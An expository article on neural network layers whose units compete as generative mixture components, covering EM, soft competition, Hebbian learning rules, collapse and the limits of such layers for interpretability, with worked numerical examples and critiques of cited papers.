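# Neural network layers whose units compete as generative models, and whether they make networks interpretable

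## What these layers are and what "interpretable" means here

A neural network is made of layers, each containing many small computing elements called units. In an ordinary layer, every unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network as a whole does its task well. It doesn't require the weights of any single unit to be understandable to a person, and in large networks they often aren't understandable.

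In a smaller family of layers, each unit instead holds a small generative model, a description of the inputs it would produce if run in reverse, and the units compete to account for each input. These are competitive generative layers. They include competitive learning networks, layers built as statistical mixture models, capsule networks with "EM routing" (higher groups of units compete for the outputs of lower ones) and slot attention (a handful of vectors compete for the parts of a scene). Supporters expect these units to be easier to read than ordinary ones, because each stands for a kind of input. Whether they are right depends on how the layers behave and on what "read" means.

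### From a weighted sum to a small model

Suppose a unit's only input is a person's height. An ordinary unit with a positive weight gives a higher output the taller the person is, so it responds most strongly to impossibly large heights. Its weight shows that the output rises with height, but not which heights occur. A generative unit might instead store a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. It matches the input best at 170, and the match weakens on either side. Drawing a few sample heights from the unit shows what it represents.

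Statisticians call one such model a component. It is usually a Gaussian, which is a bell curve for one number and a cloud of points around a mean for many numbers. A mixture model combines several components, each with a prior probability called its mixing proportion, and every data point is assumed to come from exactly one of them. This assumption is strong, since a photograph can contain both a cat and a chair, and multiple-cause models drop it.

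A component's mean often serves as a prototype, a stored typical example or average pattern to compare inputs with. For example, Christopher Bishop's textbook chapter *Mixture Models and EM* treats each pixel of a photograph as a data point whose three coordinates are its red, green and blue values. It then applies k-means, a clustering method that assigns every point to the nearest of K prototypes, moves each prototype to the average of its points, and repeats. Each prototype is a colour, so replacing every pixel with its prototype redraws the photograph in K colours. The original, at 240 by 180 pixels, takes 1,036,800 bits to transmit, and the ten-colour version takes 173,040. A person can inspect all ten prototypes at a glance, but none of them represents "sky" or "skin", and the method ignores where each pixel lies in the picture.

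### A mixture of Gaussians drawn as a network

Hinton and Ghahramani (1997), in *Generative Models for Discovering Sparse Distributed Representations*, described the mixture of Gaussians as a two-layer neural network. The bottom layer has one visible unit for each number in a data point, and the top layer has one hidden unit for each Gaussian in the mixture. To generate a data point, the network picks one hidden unit at random, with probability equal to its mixing proportion, and sets that unit's state to 1 and all the others to 0. The weights from the chosen unit to the visible units are the mean of its Gaussian, and each visible unit adds random noise to the value it receives.

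Recognition runs the other way. Someone presents a data point, assumes that one of the hidden units produced it, and wants to know which. Each hidden unit computes the probability density of the data point under its own Gaussian and multiplies that by its mixing proportion. Dividing by the total over all the hidden units then gives the answer. This is Bayes' rule:

rⱼ = πⱼ pⱼ(x) / Σₖ πₖ pₖ(x)

Here x is the data point, πⱼ is the mixing proportion of unit j, and pⱼ(x) is the density under that unit's Gaussian. The unit's responsibility, rⱼ, is its share of the credit for x. The units compete only through the denominator, which makes the shares sum to one, so one unit's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Hinton and Ghahramani noted that recognition can reuse the generative weights, and that connections among the hidden units could do the division by holding the units' total activity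 constant.

In a simple example, the input is the number 1 and two components have means 0 and 3. Both have a variance of one and a prior of one half.

| | Component with mean 0 | Component with mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the input | 1 | 4 |
| Density of the input | 0.242 | 0.054 |
| Density times prior | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Responsibility | 0.82 | 0.18 |

For any input x, the component with mean 0 has responsibility 1/(1 + e^(3x − 4.5)), which equals one half at x = 1.5, midway between the means.

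A component's responsibility for an input depends on its width and prior as well as its distance from the input. *Mixture models*, a set of lecture notes by Grosse and Srivastava, gives an example with two components whose means are 0 and 6, standard deviations 1 and 2, and priors 0.7 and 0.3. The input is 2, which is two standard deviations from each mean. The first component still has twice the density there because its standard deviation is half as large. Multiplying that 2-to-1 ratio by the 7-to-3 ratio of the priors gives odds of 14 to 3, so the first component's responsibility is about 0.82.

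A responsibility is also purely relative. If the input in the first example is −10, the component with mean 0 gets almost all the responsibility, even though the input is ten standard deviations away from its mean, because the other component fits even worse. Anyone who labels a unit by collecting the inputs for which it has high responsibility should therefore also check the density.

Dividing the credit in this way is soft competition. Hard competition gives all of it to a single winner, which discards the information about which cases were doubtful. Soft competition approaches hard competition as the components' variances shrink. If both components in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the split would change from 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.998 and 0.002. When the priors are equal and the variances are equal and approach zero, the nearest mean takes all the credit,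 and Hinton and Ghahramani identified this limit with k-means.

When all the components of a mixture have the same width, an ordinary layer followed by a softmax can compute exactly what the mixture's hidden units compute. The squared distance between an input x and a mean μ expands to x·x − 2μ·x + μ·μ. The term x·x is the same for every component, so it cancels in the division that produces the responsibilities. This leaves each component with a weighted sum of the inputs, with the mean as the weights, plus a constant. A softmax exponentiates these sums and divides each result by their total, which gives the responsibilities.

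The weights of a softmax layer are not necessarily prototypes. If the means in the example change from 0 and 3 to 1 and 4, and the priors change to about 0.05 and 0.95, the responsibilities stay the same for every input. The responsibilities therefore determine only the difference between the means. An ordinary unit can tell the two kinds of input apart with a weight of −3 and a bias of 4.5, and nobody could recover 0 and 3 from those values. If the inputs were images, such a unit's weights would show where the two kinds of image differ, but not what either kind looks like. To tie the means to typical inputs, training must also require the mixture to assign high probability to the observed data.

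(The "Gaussian mixture layers" that Chewi, Rigollet and Yan (2025), in *Gaussian mixture layers for neural networks*, proposed are something else, since they put a mixture over the layer's parameters and not over its inputs.)

### How competitive learning came to be a probability model

Neural network units were made to compete before anyone interpreted the competition probabilistically. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the early trainable networks called perceptrons, wanted one to sort patterns into two classes without a teacher. His first rule strengthened the connections that were active when the machine put a pattern in one class, and weakened those that were active when it put one in the other. Because the weights could grow without limit, whichever class had a small early majority received most of the reinforcement, and eventually every pattern ended up in it. To prevent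 this, Rosenblatt shrank all the weights by a fixed fraction before strengthening any. This kind of failure is now called collapse, and modern layers are still prone to it.

Christoph von der Malsburg, Kunihiko Fukushima, Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen each published a form of competitive learning between 1973 and 1982. Kohonen's version, the self-organizing map, arranges the units on a grid and adjusts the winner's neighbours along with the winner, so nearby units end up with similar weights. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) includes a chapter by Rumelhart and David Zipser that presents a simpler version. The units start out alike except for random differences, and each has a fixed total amount of weight. They compete to respond to each input pattern, and the unit with the largest weighted sum wins. Only the winner learns. The rule reduces each of its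 weights by a fixed proportion, then divides the amount removed equally among the weights from active inputs. Over many presentations, a unit's weights move towards the centre of the group of patterns it wins.

Rumelhart and Zipser also showed that if every pattern has the same number n of active inputs, the weight from input i to unit j settles, on average, at 1/n times the probability that i is active given that j wins. For example, suppose n is two and a unit wins two patterns equally often, one with inputs A and B active and the other with A and C. Its weights settle at one half for A and one quarter each for B and C. The weights therefore reflect how often each input is active in the patterns the unit wins, even though the learning rule contains no explicit probabilities.

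Hinton and Ghahramani argued in 1997 that one can generally view competitive learning as a slightly incorrect way of fitting a probability model called a mixture of Gaussians. Competitive learning assigns each input to a single winning unit, whereas the correct method, expectation-maximization (EM), uses responsibilities, which are the probabilities that each unit generated the input. They also viewed self-organizing maps as mixtures, with the added constraint that neighbouring units have similar weights. This constraint typically makes the model fit the data worse, but they said people impose it to make the solution easier to interpret and more like a brain, so the trade-off between fit and interpretability was already visible then. They also complained that competitive networks usually keep only the recognition weights. Leaving out the generative weights makes a network simpler to implement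 but harder to understand.

Some current work revives the idea with modern components. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) takes a single linear layer followed by ReLU and treats each output as a distance from a prototype, so a low output means a good match. A softmax over the negated distances gives the responsibilities. Oursland calls the result a neural mixture model and claims that its mathematics is identical to a classical mixture's, with only the parameterization changed. This is right about how the units compete, but the claim is weaker for the units as generative models. Each unit's "prototype" is the whole region on one side of a plane, where the ReLU output is zero. This region has no centre, and because it is unbounded, a probability density cannot be equally high across all of it. The unit's formula alone is therefore not enough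 to draw a typical input, whereas a Gaussian's is. Experiments are needed to find out whether the units come to resemble typical inputs anyway.

### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Calling a layer interpretable can mean any of three things. The first is that its weights are readable, so a person can look at a unit's parameters and see a pattern. The second is that its units are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single concept a person can name. The third is that each unit plays the causal role its label suggests, so that changing the unit changes the network's behaviour as a person would expect from the label. A layer can have any one of these properties without the other two.

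Most research on the insides of networks looks for such structure after training, which is called post hoc interpretability. Competitive generative layers are a form of built-in interpretability, where the designer tries to put the structure there from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both approaches, and the built-in methods it covers mostly force features, weights or attention to be sparse. Only a minority of work on built-in interpretability uses mixture layers.

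A generative unit's weights can be readable almost by construction. The mean of a component has the same form as an input, so if the inputs are images, one can print the mean and look at it without searching for revealing examples. But as Grosse and Srivastava show, fitting sets each mean to an average of the inputs weighted by responsibility, and an average need not resemble any of those inputs. A component that covers one group of inputs near 0 and an equal group near 6 has its mean at 3, where there may be no data. Means are also harder to read in deeper layers. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, so a component's mean is a list of activations, and a person can read it only after working out what each activation stands for.

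The design does not guarantee that each unit represents a single concept. Grosse and Srivastava imagine the daily high temperatures of Toronto and Miami for March 2014, pooled without a record of which city each came from. A mixture with two components splits the pool neatly, but people have to add the label "Miami" afterwards, and they can only because they already knew there were two cities. In most uses, nobody knows the categories in advance. Fitting a mixture means assigning high probability to the data, without reference to human categories. Several Gaussians will share a concept whose examples form a long or curved cloud, and one Gaussian may cover two concepts that overlap.

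People are also quick to supply names. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recall that labels in topic modelling imposed meaning on arbitrary clusters of words. Rumelhart and Zipser found that their units settle into stable groupings when the data have clear structure and keep shifting when the data don't. They also found that the grouping depends on the starting weights and the order of presentation, so a name that fits the units of one training run may not fit any in the next.

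The remedy is to test the label, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does when describing the neurons of trained networks. Because some neurons are redundant or suggest misleading concepts, the method checks whether each proposed concept strongly activates its neuron. The resulting concepts were about 1.5 times as likely to do so as those from the best earlier method. A generative unit needs the same check, since a clear picture of its mean does not show how wide a range of inputs it wins.

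Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected ordinary recurrent networks in the mid-2010s found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, though nobody had designed them to. Finding some nameable units in a competitive generative layer is therefore weak evidence that the design makes networks more interpretable. Researchers would have to show that the layer has more of these units, or clearer ones, than an ordinary layer trained on the same data.

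Showing that a unit has a causal role takes another kind of evidence, because a label can predict the unit's activity perfectly without showing what the rest of the network does with it. Joshi and colleagues describe this as the difference between association and intervention. If some activations in a language model predict when it will refuse a request, then one can decode refusal from that layer. To show that those activations influence refusal, researchers have to change them and see whether the refusals change. Likewise, a written description can correctly predict when a feature will be active on new text without confirming what the feature causes.

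A concept can be recognisable inside a network without affecting a particular output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) extracted recognisable concepts from a model of neutrino data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of these concepts were read-outs of quality. The part of the neutrino model that estimates direction did not need these read-outs, and imposing them did not steer its estimate. The estimate can be changed, since a different intervention moved it by 56.4 degrees.

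Competition also complicates interpretation because later layers usually receive every unit's responsibility, not just the identity of the winner. Hinton and Ghahramani observed that these graded values carry a lot of information about the input, and that some supervised networks exploit it. A later layer might rely on whether a losing unit's responsibility is 0.18 or 0.02, and then the winner's label would describe little of what passed between the layers.

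The other complication is that deleting a unit, the standard test for a causal role, redistributes its responsibility among the other units, because responsibilities sum to one. In the worked example, deleting the component with mean 0 raises the responsibility of the component with mean 3 for the input 1 from 0.18 to 1. If the network's behaviour then changes, the cause may be the missing unit or the remaining unit's increased responsibility, and the experimenter needs a further control to tell which.

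## Proofs that competition performs statistical inference

In the worked example, the components at 0 and 3 had fixed means, but a layer has to learn its means from data. If it knew which component had produced each data point, it could find each mean by averaging, but it needs the means to calculate the responsibilities with Bayes' rule. Since the late 1980s, several researchers have proved that competing units can learn both together, and that in doing so they fit a mixture model, exactly or approximately. The proofs rest on different assumptions, and some support much stronger conclusions than others about what a trained unit represents.

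### Expectation-maximization, step by step

Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step, or E-step, holds the components fixed and computes each one's responsibility for every data point. The maximization step, or M-step, holds the responsibilities fixed and refits the components. Each mean moves to the average of all the data points, weighted by that component's responsibility for them:

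μⱼ ← Σₙ rⱼ(xₙ) xₙ / Σₙ rⱼ(xₙ)

Each mixing proportion becomes its component's average responsibility. If the variances are adjustable, a similar weighted average updates them. The two steps repeat until the values settle.

Suppose the data are the four numbers −1, 1, 2 and 4, and the components again start at 0 and 3 with a variance of one and equal priors. The E-step gives these responsibilities:

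| Data point | Component at 0 | Component at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The M-step then moves the means to 0.09 and 2.91, and further rounds converge to about 0.10 and 2.90. K-means would have left the means at 0 and 3, because it assigns −1 and 1 to the first and 2 and 4 to the second, and those pairs already average 0 and 3. Hard competition leaves out the chance that the component at 3 produced the point at 1, so its means end up slightly further apart than those of the best-fitting mixture.

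A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the data, but this does not guarantee a good model. Zhang, Poupart and Trimponias (2019), in *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components*, note that arbitrarily bad local optima exist with more than two Gaussians. EM can settle in one of these, so two runs from different starting points can end with different components.

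### Soft competition follows the gradient exactly

Neural networks usually learn by gradient methods, which nudge every parameter in the direction that most improves the objective. Nowlan (1989), in *Maximum Likelihood Competitive Learning*, connected these methods to competition. He treated each competing unit as a Gaussian whose weights are its mean, and asked how the log-likelihood of an input changes as a mean moves. The log-likelihood is log Σₖ πₖ pₖ(x). Differentiating the logarithm of a sum puts the whole sum in the denominator and leaves unit j's own term in the numerator, and that ratio is the unit's responsibility. The result is

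∂ log p(x) / ∂μⱼ = rⱼ (x − μⱼ) / σ²

Each unit's mean therefore moves towards the input, in proportion to the unit's responsibility multiplied by the mean's distance from the input. In the worked example, the input is 1 and the responsibilities are 0.82 and 0.18. With a learning step of 0.1, the mean at 0 moves by 0.1 × 0.82 × 1, to about 0.08. The mean at 3 moves by 0.1 × 0.18 × (−2), to about 2.96.

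Winner-take-all learning would move the first mean to 0.1 and leave the other at 3. Nowlan showed that this update follows from replacing the sum in the likelihood with its largest term. The approximation is good when one Gaussian fits the input far better than the rest, but poor for inputs between two Gaussians. Soft competition is exact gradient ascent on the likelihood.

Nowlan also tested the difference by training a layer of Gaussian units without labels and then training a linear classifier on their outputs. On hand-drawn digits, 40 units classified 87.6% of the test patterns correctly after hard competition and 91.8% after soft competition, a gap of about seven of the 160 patterns. With 150 units, the scores were 90.1% and 94.0%. On a vowel recognition task with 20 units, they were 75.1% and 82.6%. However, the classifier received responsibilities from the soft layer and raw densities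 from the hard one, so some of the gain may have come from the form of the outputs rather than from better-placed means. Nowlan did not examine whether people could interpret the units.

### Where gradient descent and EM part ways

The M-step and the gradient step point each mean in the same direction. The M-step formula is equivalent to

μⱼ ← μⱼ + Σₙ rⱼ(xₙ)(xₙ − μⱼ) / Σₙ rⱼ(xₙ)

and the numerator is the gradient that Nowlan derived, summed over the data and multiplied by the variance. EM therefore takes a gradient step whose size depends on the component's total responsibility. *Likelihood Maximization and Moment Matching in Low SNR Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) gives a proof of this for mixtures with known mixing proportions. It also contains an argument that EM's steps are needlessly small when noise swamps the differences between components. The ranking can go the other way in other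 models. In *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (2024), which concerns networks that divide inputs among specialised sub-networks, EM needed significantly fewer iterations than gradient descent.

The difference in step size between EM and gradient descent matters most for a component that is losing the competition. Suppose a component's responsibilities add up to only 0.01 over the whole data set, and the average of the data points, weighted by those responsibilities, lies two units from the component's mean. EM divides by the total responsibility, so it moves the mean the full two units. Gradient descent doesn't, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it moves the mean by only 0.002.

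Zhang and colleagues analyzed two-component mixtures in which one component has a mixing proportion near zero, assuming unlimited data drawn from a mixture of the same form as the model. With Gaussian components, EM increases that proportion exponentially, whereas gradient descent increases it only linearly. With components for binary data, gradient descent can become trapped with one component unused, at a point from which EM always escapes. The loss there can exceed the best possible loss by an amount that grows with the number of input dimensions. In their experiments with more components and random starting points, EM ended with every component in use, while gradient descent often left some unused.

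Deep networks are almost always trained by gradient descent, so a proof that their gradients have the same form as EM's updates doesn't establish that they share EM's resistance to losing components.

### Local rules that reach the same optimum

EM and ordinary gradient training both need some central coordination. Neuroscientists and designers of brain-like chips have looked for rules in which each connection changes using only information available at its two ends. *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Nessler, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2013) presents such a rule for simulated neurons that communicate by spikes. The neurons inhibit one another, and each output spike amounts to a random draw of one cause from the posterior, the probability of each possible cause given the current input. This draw serves as the E-step. Only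 the neuron that fired then adjusts its weights, which approximates the M-step.

The rule raises a weight w by an amount proportional to e⁻ʷ − 1 if the input neuron was recently active, and lowers it by a constant if it was not. If the input is active before a fraction p of the neuron's spikes, the increases and decreases balance when p e⁻ʷ = 1, so the weight settles at log p. In Rumelhart and Zipser's competitive learning, the weights were proportional to the same kind of probability. Because the weights here are logarithms, a neuron that adds them up is in effect multiplying probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires when the inputs are independent given the cause. In one simulation, four hidden sources produced 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the inputs. Four neurons came to specialise in one source each, and their excitability came to reflect how common the sources were.

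This theory requires random, spiking neurons and a special code for the inputs. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021) adapted it to the ordinary continuous units of machine learning in *SoftHebb*. They assumed that each input comes from exactly one of K hidden causes, that K is known, and that the input's dimensions are independent given the cause. They also scaled every input and every unit's weight vector to length one. The weighted sum uₖ = wₖ·x is then the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, which is 1 for a perfect match.

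Each unit's generative model assigns an input a density proportional to exp(uₖ), and the unit's bias stores the logarithm of its prior probability. The normalizing constants are equal because exp(wₖ·x), integrated over all inputs of length one, gives the same finite number whichever way the weights point. The constants therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, which reduces to a softmax of the weighted sums plus the biases, as it does for Gaussians of equal width. The softmax output yₖ is the posterior probability of cause k under the model.

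The learning rule changes the weight from input i to unit k by

Δwᵢₖ = η yₖ (xᵢ − uₖ wᵢₖ)

where η is the learning rate. The rule is Hebbian, meaning that a connection strengthens when both its ends are active, and the subtracted term keeps the weights from growing without limit. For example, take two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal biases and the input (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sums are 0.6 and 0.8, and the softmax outputs are 0.45 and 0.55. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (1, 0.036) and (0.033, 1), so both units turn slightly towards the input.

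The theorem is that the best weights for unit k point along the average of the inputs that cause k produces, and that these weights are an equilibrium of the rule. A short argument shows why. If yₖ is the true posterior, then averaging the inputs with yₖ as the weight gives P(Cₖ) μₖ, the probability of the cause times its mean input. The average change in the unit's weights is therefore

η P(Cₖ) [μₖ − (wₖ·μₖ) wₖ]

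If wₖ has length one and points along μₖ, then wₖ·μₖ is the length of μₖ, and multiplying wₖ by it gives μₖ. The bracket is then zero, so the weights stop changing on average. Moraitis and colleagues use a longer argument in which they neglect the overlap between components and treat each as symmetric, but neither approximation is necessary.

This result is encouraging for interpretability because it makes a unit's weights a scaled picture of an average input, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. Strictly, the dimensions of an input of fixed length can't be independent, since knowing all but one of them fixes the size of the last. The components are also very broad, since exp(uₖ) is only about 2.7 times larger for a perfect match than for an input at right angles to the weights. Moraitis and colleagues allow other bases for the exponential, and for handwritten digits they chose 200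 and 1,000 by tuning. With a base of 1,000, the outputs in the small example would be 0.20 and 0.80 instead of 0.45 and 0.55. The base is in effect an assumption about how much the inputs from one cause vary, and the learning rule does not set it.

The theorem also shows only that weights already at the optimum would stay there, not that they would reach it from a random start. In practice, nobody knows K. Moraitis and colleagues used 2,000 units for a data set covering ten digits.

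### A gradient that equals the responsibility

Nowlan and Moraitis's group set out to build mixture models. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, argued that many ordinary networks already learn in the same way. Suppose a network computes a number dⱼ for each of several components, with lower numbers meaning better matches, and training minimizes the loss

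L = −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

The loss is low when at least one component matches the input well. To see how it responds to a single distance, differentiate the logarithm, which gives −1/Σₖ exp(−dₖ), and multiply by the derivative of the sum with respect to dⱼ, which is −exp(−dⱼ). The two minus signs cancel:

∂L/∂dⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ) = rⱼ

The gradient with respect to each distance equals that component's responsibility. In the worked example, the halved squared distances are 0.5 and 2, and the formula again gives 0.82 and 0.18. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, multiplies each responsibility by the effect of the component's parameters on its distance. If the distance is half the squared difference between the input and a mean, the result is Nowlan's update.

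The identity holds for any differentiable dⱼ, even one that is not a distance in the usual sense. In a July 2026 revision, Oursland describes it as a special case of Fisher's identity, which statisticians had long used in work on EM, and says the new part is recognising that standard neural network losses have this form. He also says that by "implicit EM" he means only that responsibilities weight the updates, and that he does not claim training converges. Narrowing the claim is sensible, given what Zhang and colleagues proved about vanishing components.

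Oursland draws conclusions about two common parts of neural networks, one of which is the classifier. It computes a score for each class and is trained on labelled examples with the cross-entropy loss. If the negative of each score is treated as a distance, the gradient with respect to that distance is 1 − rⱼ for the correct class and −rⱼ for every other class, where rⱼ is the responsibility of class j. He interprets this as a mixture model in which the correct responsibilities are given by the label, and training reduces the difference between them and the model's own.

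The sign affects what a unit comes to represent. Suppose the worked example were a classifier and the label assigned the input 1 to the component at 0. A step of 0.1 would move that component's mean towards the input, from 0 to about 0.02, and the other mean away from it, from 3 to about 3.04. Mixture learning moved the second mean to 2.96 instead. Classifier training rewards separating the classes, which can push a "prototype" beyond any real data.

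The other part is attention, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention compares each position's query vector with a key vector for every available position. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of vectors called values. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so Oursland regards them as responsibilities and attention as a mixture model conditioned on the query.

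In attention, the identity doesn't apply directly, because the softmax lies inside the network and the loss comes later. Oursland's revision gives the correct gradients. Each value still receives the error signal in proportion to its attention weight. But the gradient for a score is its attention weight times the difference between how much its value would raise the loss and the weighted average of this effect over all the values. Suppose two values have weights of 0.82 and 0.18, and their effects on the loss are +1 and −1. The gradients for the scores are then about 0.30 and −0.30, which are not the responsibilities. Keys in attention therefore compete to be useful for the final prediction, rather than to account for the input as the components of a mixture model do.

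### Why such a layer collapses

A network can minimize the loss −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ) without learning anything useful. If it makes every distance zero for every input, the loss reaches its lowest possible value, −log K for K components, and all the responsibilities equal 1/K. A layer of ReLU units can do this by setting its weights to zero, but its outputs then carry no information. Oursland predicted this failure in January 2026 for his single layer of ReLU units, and all 64 units died when he trained with this loss alone. He also warned that a unit with a small early lead could get larger updates, win more inputs and eventually win them all, much as had happened in Rosenblatt's machine.

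Oursland's remedy adds two penalties to the loss. The variance penalty is −Σⱼ log Var(dⱼ), where Var(dⱼ) measures how much unit j's output varies across inputs. It keeps units from dying because it grows without limit as a unit's output becomes constant. The decorrelation penalty measures how strongly the outputs of different units rise and fall together, which discourages units from becoming copies of one another.

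These penalties block the useless solution, but with them the combined loss has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it just by enlarging the weights. Doubling all the weights and biases in a ReLU layer doubles every distance, quadruples each variance and leaves the correlations unchanged. With 64 units and Oursland's settings, the variance penalty then falls by 64 × log 4, or about 89. If every input already has at least one unit at distance zero, the rest of the loss rises by at most log 64, or about 4. Each further doubling lowers the loss by a similar amount, without limit. This lack of a minimum is probably part of the reason a lower loss did not bring better features, which Oursland observed but did not explain. It also makes the softness of the competition depend on when training stops, because larger distances give sharper responsibilities.

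### What the log-determinant does in a real mixture

Oursland justified the two penalties by analogy with Gaussian mixtures. The log-density of an input under a Gaussian contains a distance term and the term −½ log det Σ. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the Gaussian's width in every direction, and its determinant measures the volume the Gaussian covers. The term rewards small covariance, because when the determinant is small, its logarithm is very negative and −½ log det Σ is large and positive. Oursland wrote the opposite, that the term penalizes components with small covariance and that a component could shrink to a point without it.

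For a single number, the term is −log σ, where σ is the standard deviation. The table compares three widths, first without the term and then with it.

| Standard deviation | Match with an input 2 away from the mean, without the term | Density of that input | Density at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 39.9 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

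Without the term, a component can only gain by growing. At a width of 100 it matches almost everything nearly perfectly, and at an infinite width it would match every input equally well. The term penalizes growth, because a component that spreads over more space must assign a lower density to each part of it. But the term doesn't stop a component from shrinking. If a component sits exactly on one data point, its density there rises without bound as its width approaches zero, and so does the likelihood of the whole data set, as long as another component covers the remaining data. This is a well-known defect of Gaussian mixtures, and people who fit them have to prevent it by other means, such as a lower limit on the widths.

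In a new section of the July 2026 revision, Oursland derives the correct term for components built from linear layers and notes that it prevents unlimited growth but does not fix the single-point defect. But a later section repeats the earlier claim that the term stops a component from shrinking to zero covariance.

The analogy with Gaussian components partly holds. In a layer that computes distances from weighted sums, small weights correspond to wide components, because the distance grows slowly as the input changes. Setting all the weights to zero gives a useless solution with infinitely wide components. The variance penalty and the log-determinant both discourage this solution by favoring larger weights. In a real Gaussian, larger weights also increase the squared distance of every input that is not exactly at the mean, which opposes further growth in the weights. The ReLU layer lacks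 this opposing effect, because an input at distance zero stays there however large the weights become.

The decorrelation penalty has no counterpart in a mixture model. A mixture has a separate covariance matrix for each component, and none of their determinants depends on how two components relate. Two identical components, each with half the prior, fit the data exactly as well as one component with the full prior, so the likelihood does not penalize copies. The penalty instead resembles the log-determinant of the covariance matrix of the units' outputs across the data. For two units with unit variance and correlation ρ, that determinant is 1 − ρ², which falls from 1 to 0.19 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Maximizing such a determinant is a way to make a layer's outputs informative and varied, which is a separate goal from fitting a mixture.

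### When a softmax output is not a posterior

Oursland calls rⱼ the posterior probability that component j explains the input. Bayes' rule gives such a probability only if each component has a probability density, which must integrate to one over all possible inputs. A ReLU distance d can't provide one, because the region where d is zero, meaning a perfect match, is unbounded. If d = ReLU(x − 2), for example, exp(−d) equals 1 for every input below 2, so its integral over all inputs is infinite and no constant can turn it into a density.

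If the absolute value replaces ReLU, the total of each unit's exponential over all inputs is still infinite when there is more than one input dimension, because the unit measures deviation along only one direction and its output stays the same along all the others. If the inputs are bounded, as image pixels are, the total is finite but differs from unit to unit. A proper posterior would then have to divide each unit's exponential by its own total before comparing them, which Oursland's softmax does not do.

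His revision solves the problem by giving each component a full square matrix of weights and including the log-determinant. The responsibilities are then exact posteriors under a Gaussian mixture. For images of 784 pixels, however, each component would need 614,656 weights instead of 784. Restricting the matrix to its diagonal reduces the number to 784 again, but requires assuming that the pixels vary independently within each component.

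The gradient identity holds in all these cases because it follows from the softmax function and does not require the units to define probability densities. The softmax outputs of a ReLU layer sum to one and control how much each unit learns from an input. Calling them posteriors also implies that each unit describes how its inputs arise, which is unfounded for a ReLU layer.

### From learning to meaning

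When the components are proper densities and training maximizes the likelihood, the proofs establish that each mean ends up as a weighted average of real inputs, but not that those inputs form a natural group. For example, two Gaussians with adjustable widths, fitted to numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, will typically each settle on about half the range. Every step of the fitting is valid inference under the model, even though the numbers don't fall into two natural groups.

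Moraitis and colleagues argue that their layer learns to predict labels it has never seen, but they assume that each label depends on the input's hidden cause in a fixed way. This assumption is the theory's only link to human categories. They point out that the cause of a handwritten digit is a combination of the digit and a writing style, so a unit that learns a true cause would represent something like "a slanted 7". Someone who knows the labels can group such units by digit afterwards, but the theorem gives no way to tell which units belong together when the data has no labels.

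Oursland suggests that because responsibilities appear in the gradients, we can already tell during training which component accounts for an input. He adds that understanding why a component is responsible for an input requires further analysis.

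## Theoretical limits of one explanation per input

A mixture model assumes that a single component generates each input, so it can't represent the "slanted 7" that Moraitis and colleagues describe by combining a component for "7" with another for "slanted". It needs a separate component for each pairing of digit and style. Ten digits in five styles require 50 components, whereas a model that lets causes act together needs 15 units. Each further way in which the inputs vary multiplies the number of components, but only adds to the number of combinable units.

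### Counting combinations

Ten independent yes-or-no features, such as whether a photograph contains a cat, a chair or a window, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A mixture needs 1,024 components to distinguish all of them, while a multiple-cause model needs ten units. Hinton and Ghahramani stated the general rule that there must be at least 2ⁿ units for the winning unit's identity to carry n bits of information on average. Soft competition has the same limit because, under the model, its graded responsibilities express only uncertainty about which single component produced the input, so an even split between "cat" and "chair" means that one or the other produced it, not both.

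Covering every combination of ten binary features takes at most 1,024 components, but far fewer can cover most inputs when features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in only 5% of inputs, about 60% of inputs have no features and another 32% have exactly one, so 11 components cover about 91% of the data. The layer needs the most components when features often occur together.

A mixture can also fit data without distinguishing the combinations of features. If the input is ten independent yes-or-no numbers, a single component that stores ten probabilities fits perfectly. But it responds the same way to every input, so its response doesn't show which features are present. A single component can no longer fit perfectly when each feature affects several numbers, because those numbers then rise and fall together.

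Montúfar and Morton (2012), in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?*, proved that a mixture model can need far more parameters than a multiple-cause model to represent the same distributions. Their multiple-cause model is the restricted Boltzmann machine, in which any number of binary hidden units can be on at once and each one shifts the odds of every visible unit. The mixture's components treat the visible units as independent. With ten hidden and 14 visible units, the machine has 164 parameters. A mixture that can reproduce every distribution the machine can represent needs 1,024 components, which have 15,359 parameters. Only the hardest distributions require that many components, and others need far fewer. Montúfar and Morton also showed that a restricted Boltzmann machine generally can't represent every mixture that has the same number of parameters.

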